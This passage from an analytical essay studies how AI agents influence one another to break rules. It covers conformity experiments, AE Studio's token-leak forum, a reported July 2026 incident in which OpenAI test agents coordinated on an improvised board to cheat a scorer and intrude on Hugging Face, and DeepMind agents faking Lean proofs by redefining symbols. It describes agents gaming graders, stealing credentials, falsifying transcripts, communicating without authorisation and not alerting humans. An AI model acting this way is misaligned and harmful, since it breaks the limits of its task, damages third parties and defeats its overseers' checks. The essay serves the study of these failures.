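Recruitment explains only some of the violations that follow a reversal. With one reversal the agent opened the folder in 48% of runs, but it would have done so in about 33% anyway, so the reversal accounts for roughly a third of the violations. With eight reversals the share is a little over half. Even the smaller effect could be enough for rule-breaking to keep spreading. If one agent's reversal adds 15 percentage points to the chance that each of nine colleagues breaks the rule, it recruits 9 × 0.15 = 1.35 of them on average, which is more than one.

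The insistent teammates also claimed to have read the file, yet violations still fell to 11%, so hearing that others have broken a rule is not enough to make an agent break it too. Unlike the insistent teammates, those who changed their minds had first sided with the rule and didn't press anyone to break it. To find out which of these differences matters, researchers would need to test teammates who open the file without having promised not to and without recommending it.

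People sometimes resist more when a group presses them. NUS Computing's *When AI Talks in Groups* describes an experiment in which five AI agents that disagreed with a person were less persuasive than three. The researchers attribute this to reactance, the tendency to push back when one's freedom to decide seems threatened. A language model may resist pressure for a simpler reason. Its training probably included many examples of refusing when someone argues for breaking a rule, and far fewer of what to do when a colleague quietly changes course.

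### Conformity or reasonable inference

Laurmaa suggests that an agent treats a teammate's reversal as new information. Suppose agent 1 in the software company posts that it will leave the tests on, as the rules require, and an hour later posts that it has switched them off. Agent 2 might reasonably wonder whether someone has changed the rule, because agent 1 knew about it and had meant to obey. If agent 1 had argued against the rule from the start, it would have shown only that it wanted to break it.

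Check Point's scenario made this inference easier, because the board included an unverified message that the restriction had been lifted. The tested agent could have taken the eight reversals as confirmation of that message from eight colleagues. It had also relied on its colleagues while it was still obeying the restriction. In one run it posted that "all agents confirm restriction is explicit", then opened the folder after those agents reversed.

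The teammates' reversal may also suggest to an agent that opening the folder has no bad consequences, since they opened it and nothing bad seemed to happen to them. The GPT-5.6-Luna agents that followed their partners in the joint-bonus experiment that Rzeczpospolita reported may have made a similar inference.

An agent might open the folder to conform with its teammates or because it infers from their reversals that the rule has lapsed. To separate these explanations, researchers could have each reversing teammate add that the restriction still applies and that nobody has permission to open the folder. Any remaining rise in violations would then need another cause, such as conformity or the apparent lack of punishment. Researchers could test whether the lack of punishment matters by having the teammate report a reprimand. They could also remove the message about the lifted restriction and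 see how much of the rise remains.

The inference wouldn't excuse the agent, which could have asked for help instead. But the remedy depends on whether the agent drew that inference. A verified statement from the folder's owner that the rule still applies should stop an agent that wrongly believes it has lapsed, but may do little for one that follows the group whatever the rule is.

Another approach is to examine the model's internal representations. An agent that has drawn an inference from its peers' answers should change its view, while one that merely conforms might change its answer but keep its view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) measured how strongly four models still represented the premise of their original answer after giving in to a majority, relative to cases where their peers had agreed with them. The ratio was 1.35 for Qwen3.5-4B, which gave in 8% of the time, and 0.06 for Llama,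 which gave in 90% of the time.

This would suggest that Llama really changed its view, but the measure is not yet reliable enough to confirm it. Llama's ratio rose to 0.34 when the researchers changed one setting. In Llama and one other model, merely mentioning an alternative premise lowered the reading about as much as giving in did. The researchers present the comparison between models as an observation, not a finding.

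### An agent tuned to be undecided

Check Point adjusted the scenario until the agent broke the rule in roughly half of runs. This is a sensible way to detect influence because the rate can rise or fall, but it also means the reversals acted on an agent already close to opening the folder.

We can estimate how reversals would affect a firmer agent by assuming that they multiply the odds of a violation (the chance of a violation divided by the chance of none) by the same factor for every agent. Four reversals multiplied the odds by 3.6 and eight multiplied them by 62. An agent that opens the folder in 1% of runs when left alone would then open it in about 3.5% with four reversals and 39% with eight. The 39% estimate is fragile, because it would drop to 29% if eight reversals had produced a violation rate of 97% instead of 98%.

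The assumption may not hold at low levels of pressure. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) placed agents in simulated social networks and found that their opinions barely moved under light pressure, shifted sharply at a threshold, and levelled off under heavy pressure. An agent well below its threshold might ignore several reversals. The threshold also varied by model, and Check Point tested only one model, which it did not name, in one scenario, so @IT is right to warn against expecting 98% elsewhere.

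The main results are unlikely to be due to chance, because the researchers could repeat each condition hundreds of times. Even with only 200 runs per condition, the 15-point effect of a single reversal would be well outside the margin of error.

Check Point has a commercial interest in the outcome, and Laurmaa's article ends by recommending one of its products, which can block an agent from opening a restricted folder. That is a reason to want an independent replication, although a firm trying to frighten customers would have had little reason to report that open persuasion backfires.

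The main series is also ambiguous. With ten teammates, eight reversals left only two who had not reversed, so the agent may have responded to the growing number who broke the rule or to the shrinking number who kept it.

### Asch's experiment with language models

Psychologists have studied the effect of holdouts since the 1950s, when Solomon Asch asked people easy questions after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. People often went along with the group, but much less often if one actor dissented. De Marzo has run a version of the experiment on language models, which has not yet been peer-reviewed. He argues in PsyPost's *artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that a century of such research can help anticipate failures in groups of AI agents. Results from August to October 2026 suggest that only some of this research applies to AI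 agents.

The number of peers seems to matter less than how close their answer is to what the model would have said itself. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model it tested conformed, but that ten peers often had no more effect than five, and sometimes less. Models readily adopted an answer close to their own and almost never a distant one. The paper concludes that the way to manufacture conformity is a series of small, plausible steps, each suggested by a few agents.

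Check Point's agent, in contrast, broke the rule much more often with eight reversals than with four. This may be because the tenth repetition of an answer gives a model no new information, while each reversal is a separate decision by a colleague that had intended to obey. The result on close alternatives does fit Check Point's scenario, where the agent was close to opening the folder from the start.

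The evidence conflicts on whether a single dissenter reduces conformity. In Asch's experiment, one ally reduced it from about 32% to 5.5%. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) gave twelve models seven peers each. On average, the models conformed in 13.3% of cases when all seven peers were wrong and 14.1% when one was correct, a difference that could easily be chance. The correct peer helped large models slightly but made some small and medium ones more likely to conform.

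A month earlier, *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) had found that a dissenter does reduce conformity. Across 23 models, one wrong peer overturned 11.2% of a model's correct answers on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and four unanimous peers overturned 22.8%. When one peer in an otherwise wrong group gave the correct answer, the figure was 15.3%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, a dissenter reduced conformity from about 71% to 55%.

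The researchers traced this benefit to what the dissenter said rather than to the break in unanimity. That may explain part of the conflict, since a dissenter who offers nothing useful would then help little. The mechanism would also differ from the usual account of Asch's results, in which an ally makes it easier to stand apart from the group. At the software company, an agent that silently leaves its tests on might protect its colleagues less than one that posts a message saying it has checked and the rule still applies.

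The same researchers found that more forceful peers were not more persuasive, which agrees with Check Point's result. They also found that a model's tendency to give in depended on what it could verify for itself, not on its size. Asking was the only way Check Point's agent could verify the claim that the restriction had been lifted.

As with the song recommendations, no model in these experiments had to break a rule to follow its peers, so the experiments are weaker evidence about whether peers can lead a model to do something forbidden.

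### When open pressure works

Other experiments on rule-breaking are less reassuring about direct pressure than Check Point's. For example, the model Raghav tested often gave away a secret when a peer pressed for it.

AE Studio, an AI company, gave coding agents a bug to fix and a private token to keep secret. HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* reports that the agents could visit a forum where 24 other AI agents offered help only to those who posted their token and ran an installation script. In 181 trials, the agents posted the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. On an ordinary help forum, the rates were 2% and 0%.

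The forum offered a trade, which may work better than an argument because the agent gets something it needs. When the researchers told agents that this was their last attempt before another model replaced them, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of those without the warning, according to 24tv.ua's *Дослідження показало, як ШІ-агенти розкривають секрети під тиском інших ботів*. GPT-6.1-Sol kept the token secret in all 50 of its trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 were responsible for many of the leaks. Because models differ this much, Check Point's unnamed model may simply be unusually good at resisting open pressure.

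Advice from a peer may also be more effective when combined with other pressures. Seoul Shinmun's *승인은 나중에 받자” 부추기자…AI 에이전트, 기밀정보 무단 공개* (2026) describes a study of six models by researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi, McGill University and elsewhere. The researchers varied whether a peer recommended skipping a safety procedure, whether the agent remembered earlier exceptions, and whether a manager told it to act first and get approval later. Agents disclosed confidential information without authorisation in 16.5% of cases with none of these pressures, 60.1% with two combined and 50.3% with all three. These figures don't isolate the peer's effect.

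### What the agent leaves out of its account

Check Point's agent gave no explanation for about 90% of the more than 400 violations that followed at least one reversal. It explained the other 40 or so by citing the message about the lifted restriction, and never gave a teammate's behaviour as a reason. This is limited evidence against peer influence because the agent explained so few violations. Even if agents mentioned their peers in 7% of explanations, a run of 40 without a mention would happen about one time in 20.

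Even so, a company that reads only the agent's own log would find either an unexplained violation or a misleading explanation. The evidence of influence comes from comparing runs with and without reversals, which an investigator can't do from a single incident. Laurmaa therefore recommends recording every message an agent receives before it acts, and the order in which they arrive. A filter for malicious instructions would find nothing in those messages, so he also suggests a review whenever several agents abandon the same restriction within a short time.

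Asking an agent afterwards can help establish whether it ran a script. 24tv.ua reports that AE Studio's agents volunteered only 15 of the 117 cases in which they had run the script, but admitted 109 when someone asked directly. An agent can check its history to confirm that it ran a script, but the history can't show whether it would have done so without its peers, because a run without them never took place.

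## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents influenced one another for days without a script or an experimenter, unlike Check Point's agent, which read updates from ten scripted teammates. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reconstructed what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), using the agents' messages and transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. OpenAI published its own explanation, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report on 26 August, the same day as the independent investigation.

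### From a call for help to an attack

On 7 July OpenAI restarted a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, which ran on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into a piece of practice software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag", as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw, so many agents had a task that was unintentionally impossible.

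OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. But they all used one internal service that supplied software packages, and some discovered that they could leave text there for others to read. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, having concluded that its task was impossible, left a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the service as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

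Most of the messages were about cheating. According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents had a way to produce the flag for any task within four hours. They didn't simply submit it, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed a scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this. Wijk and colleagues think the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting what they already had, in which case the attack served no purpose.

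The belief about the scorer spread much like the planted errors in the experiments on cascading failures. Some agents had read the paper, others read on the board that the scorer was strict, and hundreds then planned their work around that belief. Their agreement added no evidence for it, because none of them had seen the scorer operate.

On the morning of 9 July, a second agent took over PHASEONE10841's notes. It had the same task and a much larger budget for its run. It became the board's main coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, mostly for projects to deceive the scorer. Meanwhile, some agents hoped to find records on Hugging Face that would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them, 38148c, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board.

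Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. Another agent repeated the method and posted its version, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon, about 60% of the traffic on the board was about the attack. About 700 agents took part in total.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large number of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis ranked as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that something outside the agents shut them down. The remaining agents did not call off the attack, and Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, by which time agents were attacking its own systems, and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

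### What the investigators could see

OpenAI limited the investigation by Wijk and colleagues to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards, built by agents in May, and most of the later attack on OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts come from that week. How the behaviour arose in training was also outside the investigation's scope, though it matters a great deal for explaining why so many agents joined.

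OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. It withheld some figures about the test runs and some details of how it had trained the main model, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note a removal.

Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading. It once failed to mention that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine test. They could not rule out that the model had lied to them.

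The figure of 1,200 agents is more reliable than the figure of 700, because it is close to what a plain text search found, while the lower figure depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement of which agents were taking part. Descriptions of why the agents acted depend even more on that judgement.

Nobody could replay the events with a message removed, which is the most serious limit for the question of recruitment. OpenAI had deactivated the main model after the incident, so Wijk and colleagues could not run it and had only a record of what happened, as with Joey and Ian.

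### How many joined, and why

The 700 attackers were about 58% of the 1,200 agents that used the board. This understates how readily agents joined, because some had stopped running before the attack began. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% quickly joined in a group of 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it started. The investigators counted an agent as taking part if it attacked Hugging Face or did something that clearly helped, such as searching for exposed credentials. Some of these agents may have helped only briefly.

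They also had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and tag each one with every reason it had expressed:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring because the opportunity was there | 44 |
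| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group, or returning a favour | 21 |

The counts add up to 367, so the average agent had between three and four reasons. Only 3 of the 100 agents did not want information about the scorer, so at least 22 of the 25 with an assignment also wanted it. An agent could want to understand the scorer for its own benefit and still have learned from the board that Hugging Face was the place to look. The counts therefore don't show that other agents recruited 25 and that the remaining 75 came on their own.

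The tags also record only the reasons an agent stated. Check Point's agent never gave its teammates' behaviour as a reason, although comparison runs showed that their behaviour had an effect. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the tags in detail.

Even with these doubts, the table suggests that agents rarely needed a new goal before they joined. Nearly all of them wanted to know about the scorer, as they had before anyone thought of attacking Hugging Face. A recruiter only had to persuade them that the attack would serve a purpose they already had, which is presumably much easier than getting an agent that is writing a code library to care about whales.

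### Evidence that agents recruited one another

The most convincing cases of recruitment are those where an agent gave up its own chance of success. The board's research into the scorer often depended on experiments that could wreck the run of the agent that tried them. Even a successful experiment mostly benefited other agents. The coordinator appointed long-running agents as recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to volunteer.

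One agent, KAM1196A, promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that its own score was already lost, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should keep its promise. KAM1196A hesitated over an irreversible step but decided to go ahead, though Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that it did. A different agent still had a very large budget and worried about throwing it away. When the others told it to go ahead, it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

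A common cause would not easily explain why agents volunteered for experiments that put their own runs at risk. If they were only reacting in the same way to impossible tasks, each would have tried to save its own run. However, the recruiters chose their targets well, because many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose. These volunteers had already seen their flag by an illegitimate route and believed that the scorer would fail them for it. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments removed its own version minutes before submitting its work, because it judged that the risk to its score outweighed what the others would learn.

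These experiments were part of the cheating on the test. OpenAI provides the clearest single case from the attack on Hugging Face itself. An agent set out to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused when it recognised that its task did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued.

The timing also suggests recruitment. Only about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before an agent confirmed the way into Hugging Face's servers, and over 90% took part afterwards. The agents had the same weights and the same kind of task throughout, but now they knew of a method that one of them had found. This fits Drexler's point that copies which can't communicate can't act together on something only one of them knows. It is harder to say whether the others also needed persuading, because the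 post gave them both an opportunity and an example.

Several agents contributed to the events that led to the attack. PHASEONE10841 suggested that agents on the board look for Hugging Face credentials. 38148c, which probably received the job from another agent, found the credentials and later found the way in. A third agent repeated the method, and a fourth saw this, left its own project and set up a place on the board to organise the attack.

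Shutting down the coordinator, the most influential agent, might have achieved little. It sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. But the coordinator did not lead the attack on Hugging Face. By 11 July its share of assignments had fallen to around 5%, and other agents had taken over.

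### Evidence of a common cause

The agents also invented the same things separately, which indicates how alike they were. PHASEONE10841 started its message board in the July tests without knowing that other agents had begun posting elsewhere about five hours earlier. There had also been boards before July. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent in a training run on 12 May that left a note asking others to upload a file it needed. By the next day other agents had found notes of this kind, and a board grew out of them. OpenAI wiped the messages when it rebuilt the service on 6 July, so the July agents could not have copied the idea by reading them.

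Two agents on the board appear to have invented mailboxes independently, and others copied at least some of the later ones. On the evening of 9 July, an agent set up a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. It told other agents, and some of them began to use mailboxes. Around eight hours after that, an agent looked at another agent's new mailbox, noted that this was a useful convention and made its own. By the end of 13 July, the agents had sent 19,504 messages through mailboxes. A count of mailboxes would not show which ones agents had invented independently and which they had copied.

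Attempts to falsify transcripts followed a similar pattern. At least three agents seem to have succeeded before the one whose method became popular. That agent posted instructions that others could easily follow. Two of the earlier three apparently did not post such instructions, and the third stopped running seconds after it succeeded. In this case the common cause produced the idea several times, but the idea spread only after an agent explained it to the rest.

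When replies began to arrive, the agent PHASEONE10841 concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. According to Wijk and colleagues, it did not fully understand that its own message had inspired the others.

The main model's training gave all its copies some of the same tendencies. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. This training took place while agents were using the earlier message board. If agents did better in training when they used the board, training would have strengthened the habit, and every copy in July would have started with it. OpenAI did find that unauthorised communication became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the model.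 Earlier agents may thus have influenced later ones through the weights, without sending them messages, and by July that influence would have been a common cause of the copies' behaviour.

A rough comparison of the two models suggests that an agent's weights affected whether it joined the attack. A search found 1,074 copies of the research model and 122 of GPT-5.6 Sol that had dealt with the board, and both models had the same access to it. If 95% of 700 attackers were copies of the research model and 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, then about 62% of the research model's copies joined the attack, compared with about 29% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The two groups may have differed in when they ran and how long they had. Still, more than a quarter of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents apparently joined an attack that copies of another model had started and led.

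Some agents had taken the first steps of the July attack in May, without the encouragement that the July agents got from their board. On 13 May an agent in training could not find a file it needed, guessed that Hugging Face might have it, and searched the site using a credential that someone had left exposed online. On 26 May other agents found six exposed credentials and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that the events of 26 May were connected to the July attack, but they make it more likely that some July agents would have tried Hugging Face without prompting. A lone agent would probably not have got as far as the group did.

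All the agents also shared the same test conditions. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. It later built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model has ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. With those in place, far fewer agents would presumably have started compromising infrastructure, so there would have been far fewer to recruit.

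Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. Anderson recounts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did something similar in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Two developers' models therefore found ways to communicate in cybersecurity tests, so the behavior is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. This does not show that Anthropic's agents would have followed one another into an attack on the same scale.

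After 13 July, the material that agents had left behind also drew in agents that had never interacted with them. A later group rediscovered the board and adopted some of its conventions. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code from the earlier attack and used them to regain control of the service that had hosted the board, without any other agent having to persuade them or even be running at the time.

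### The few that refused

The agents generally knew that they were doing something wrong. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol search samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs of this, and found many agents acknowledging that the attack was outside their task and none concluding that it was allowed. One agent conceded that the attack was out of scope, but gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing. It was citing both a problem that the agents shared and the behaviour of the others.

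Wijk and colleagues report that one agent worked out that another had probably uploaded malicious data to Hugging Face. It called this malicious activity and decided to stay away from it entirely. A second agent had obtained a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's running machines. It chose to do neither because of the ethical risk, but it kept its stolen credentials and carried on exploring.

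One agent had gained access to an email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It first asked on the board for consent or a veto. An agent named 38148C vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access, and the first agent obeyed. 38148C objected although it seems to have been the agent that had found the credentials and the way into Hugging Face.

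OpenAI reports more refusals. It says "some agents" refused to take part, and quotes one that called the attack clearly unethical and another that recognised it as hacking and declined. It also says some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data, whereas Anderson, writing in the same month, had no evidence of any agent trying to stop the others. OpenAI does not say how many agents refused. There can't have been many among the 533, because fewer than 54 of them failed to join quickly, and some of those may have been busy with other work.

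None of the refusals reached a human. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that had considered alerting a person, but none that tried. One decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Another observed that there was no user to tell. No agent looked for another way to reach a person. Some took their concerns to the board instead, as if it were the proper authority. One of them saw a private key in some logs and called on the other agents to contain the leak.

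If the agents in the 1,300 transcripts had decided independently whether to report, the absence of any reports would mean that each had at most about a 0.2% chance of reporting, far below the 20% in the example of the ten reviewers. But nearly all of them had the same weights, and they had no obvious way to reach anyone, so a single shared obstacle could explain why none reported. Giving agents a reporting channel might change the result considerably, though the incident can't show by how much because these agents had none.

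The agents that left also did little to weaken the group. Each one reduced the number of attackers by only one, and the attack did not need every agent to take part, unlike collusion in Drexler's design.

### Why 90% is not the rate for agents in general

The figure of over 90% is for agents that were already close to misbehaving. OpenAI's test did not give agents a link to the message board. Agents usually found it because they had an impossible task and were searching the package service for a way to cheat. Agents that solved their task by permitted means had little reason to look there.

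OpenAI's figures show how strong this selection was. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and 198 of them had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that a model had solved. The agents that drove the incident also used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning, which gave them more time to exhaust legitimate approaches.

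The four-hour condition may have further selected for agents that responded favorably to what they found. Those agents probably stayed, while an agent that read a few messages and went back to its own task may not have counted among the 533.

An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose 10% of all agents are inclined to cheat when they get stuck, and 95% of these would join an attack if they came across one, compared with 10% of the other agents. If every agent saw the board, about 19% would join. But if 95% of the agents that find the board are inclined to cheat, the investigators will see 91% of those that find it join, even though each agent behaves the same way in both cases.

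The share that joined depends heavily on which agents go into the denominator:

| Group | Number of agents | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents in the test, if there were only 20,000 | 20,000 | 3.5% |
| Agents that used the board by 13 July | about 1,200 | about 58% |
| Agents active during the attack and on the board for four hours before it | 533 | over 90% |

The figure of 20,000 is the smallest number that "tens of thousands" would normally mean, so the true share in the first row is probably lower. That share does not measure how often agents refused, because most of them never saw the board. The rate for a typical agent shown such a board could be almost anywhere between the values in the first and last rows.

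At the software company with ten coding agents, the readers of a bad suggestion would be selected differently. The agents share a message board by design, so even those with no wish to cheat would read the suggestion, and a smaller proportion might follow it. But they would also have better reason to trust what they read, because the company had told them to use the board. In Google DeepMind's experiment with a hundred agents, described in the next section, many agents objected to cheating.

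At most a few per cent of the agents in the test took part in the attack, but Hugging Face still suffered a serious intrusion because the board brought together the agents most willing to join. A developer that tests randomly chosen agents one at a time could therefore find a low rate of misconduct and still be unprepared for a self-selected group like this one.

### Whether training taught agents to defer

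OpenAI lists four patterns of misbehaviour behind the incident: cheating for reward, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation and adopting goals from other agents. The last two may both come from how the company trains its models to work in teams.

In some training tasks, a model can delegate part of its work to other agents, called subagents, which can then communicate with each other. A subagent gets its instructions from another agent and succeeds by carrying them out. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began when models generalised from this training to situations where nobody had permitted them to collaborate. It often started when an agent left a note for itself and another agent found it.

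The same subagent training may have taught agents to obey one another. Wijk and colleagues point out that agents received requests and assignments on the board that they may have taken for instructions. One researcher noted that training agents to collaborate could explain this. That explanation is plausible, but testing it was outside the scope of the investigation.

Some of the agents' behaviour fits it well. When a recruiter asked one agent to sacrifice its run, the agent reasoned that "We should obey collective." When one of the attack's leaders asked the others to hold off while it prepared the next step, they waited for its permission. Many agents did part of the group's work without much thought about whether it would help with their own task, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

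But the agents often did not defer to each other. One complained that another had ignored requests to pause and was blocking everyone else's work, and agents sometimes overwrote each other's files. Only a quarter of the joiners in the table mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. The agents also had a selfish reason to cooperate, because a general way to deceive the scorer would have helped each of them. A developer could test the hypothesis by training two versions of a model that differ only in whether they were trained to work as subagents, then giving both the same unauthorised assignment from a peer.

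If the hypothesis is right, recruitment and common cause could both help explain the attack. Training would have made all copies of the model equally ready to take orders from a peer, and the orders would then have come through messages on the board. A message that worked on one copy would probably work on many others, and an outbreak among 1,000 copies is much larger on average when that happens.

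OpenAI's planned remedies address both parts. It is rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, which would remove the reason most agents came to the board. It is also building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stick to their task when they meet persuasive peers. The second remedy is harder to get right because OpenAI still wants its agents to work in teams, and a subagent that distrusted every instruction would be useless.

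On 13 July, after one agent had mistakenly posted under another's name, some of the agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. Nineteen of them published keys that day, and together they sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed order without checking the signature. Even a valid signature proved only that the order came from the agent that held the key, and OpenAI had not authorized any of these agents to direct the others. An agent therefore has to judge whether the sender is entitled to give it orders, even when the signature is valid.

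## Google DeepMind's hundred agents: cheating spreads, then resistance

Almost none of the agents on OpenAI's message board objected to the attack on Hugging Face, and none told a person about it. In an experiment that Google DeepMind published in September 2026, about a quarter of the agents objected when others cheated, but their objections did very little to stop the cheating. The DeepMind agents also ran on a single model, so sharing a model doesn't by itself make agents follow a misbehaving agent.

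### A weak grader

Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind ran 100 agents on Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents had the same weights and core instructions, which presented them as peers at a scientific conference. Each also had a randomly chosen persona with its own field of mathematics. The researchers wanted to see how a large group would collaborate. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that nobody had set out to test for cheating.

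The agents had to prove 71 statements in Lean 4, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Some were easy exercises and some were questions that mathematicians have not yet answered. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library. When the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library and permanently locked the problem, so only the first agent to submit an accepted proof got credit.

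The instructions required genuine proofs and warned that the system would detect any attempt to get around the checks and give it no credit. But Kumari (2026) explains in *Can AI agents police each other?* that the grader was much weaker than this suggested. It searched each file for a short list of banned commands, compared the fixed parts of the file with the original, and ran the code through Lean. It did not fully check that the code proved the intended statement.

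The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had honestly solved 37 problems. An agent called prover-theta then found that the grader cut off answers containing nested brackets. It got around this by giving its answer a short name and submitting the name. While doing so, it noticed that the list of banned commands had only four entries and left out local notation, which lets a programmer change what a symbol means within one file.

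Suppose the problem is to prove that every number of a certain kind is prime. An agent could redefine the symbol for "is prime" so that it is true of every number. The theorem's text stays the same, so the grader's comparison finds nothing wrong. Lean then correctly confirms that the redefined statement holds, although the agent has proved nothing about prime numbers.

Prover-theta saved the trick in its memory as a breakthrough for future runs. By 12:43 the system had marked the other 34 problems as solved.

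### How many followed

Prover-theta did not need to persuade anyone, because the system published its fake proofs automatically. Agents that were browsing the library for good techniques found the fakes, worked out how they functioned and copied the method into their own reference files. Agents later passed it on in private messages too. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, his newsletter on AI research, gives the researchers' division of the agents into four groups:

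| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the trick |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated at first, then used the trick |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use the trick and objected to it |
| Unaware solvers | 62% | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

Most of the 86% of agents that didn't use the trick never noticed it. Apart from prover-theta, 37 agents noticed it, of which 13 used it and 24 objected. So about 35% of the agents that could have followed prover-theta did so, compared with over 90% of the agents that had been on OpenAI's board for several hours.

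Even the 35% is a little uncertain, because none of the four groups covers agents that noticed the trick, declined to use it and said nothing. Either there were no such agents or the researchers counted them in one of the four groups.

The timing suggests that most of the 13 learned the trick from others. The agents had spent about 95 hours on the problems, combined, when one of them found the trick after 57 minutes. At that rate, the other 99 agents would be expected to make only about 0.5 independent discoveries in the next 27 minutes. The rate could have risen, because the easy problems were probably gone by then and more agents may have been stuck and looking for a shortcut. But independent discovery is unlikely to explain most of the cheating, given the accounts of agents copying fakes from the library.

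### Why some honest agents gave in

The converts are the clearest cases of recruitment because they held back at first. One of them, prover-mu, took the warning about zero credit seriously until it saw that other agents' fake proofs had passed. It then wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Check Point's agent may have made the same inference, but unlike prover-mu, it never gave its teammates' behaviour as a reason.

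Prover-mu was right that the grader did not catch the cheats, but the rule against cheating still applied. The instructions had combined the rule with a false threat, and any agent that read the library could discover that it was false. A company might therefore do better to state a rule without threatening a punishment it can't deliver. DeepMind's experiment doesn't test this, because every agent received the same warning.

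Other converts gave in because they kept losing. Prover-nu tried to beat the cheats "with math alone", but started cheating after they claimed problems it was working on. Prover-zeta wrote of an "ethical dilemma" and then cheated faster as the supply of problems shrank.

The lock on solved problems put honest agents at a disadvantage. After the discovery, agents claimed a problem every 48 seconds on average. If an agent needed ten minutes for an honest proof, others would have claimed about 13 of the 34 remaining problems in that time, perhaps including the one it was working on. Fake proofs would have harmed honest agents much less if the system had let several agents earn credit for the same problem. The coding agents in the software company would face similar pressure if the company credited each task to whichever agent finished it first.

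### What the objectors did

The first objector in the press accounts is prover-beta, which lost a difficult problem and checked the library to see how another agent had solved it. It found the redefined symbols and wrote privately to three other agents: "I am appalled to inform you that we have been swindled!" It also filed bug reports asking for the cheats to be disqualified, and recorded in its research journal that it would stop proving theorems until the organisers put things right.

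Prover-rho made the matter public. It first wrote a test file to confirm that a fake proof would pass, but did not submit one. It then filed a report describing the method, told the other agents on the public board not to use it, called the conference "a sham" and left.

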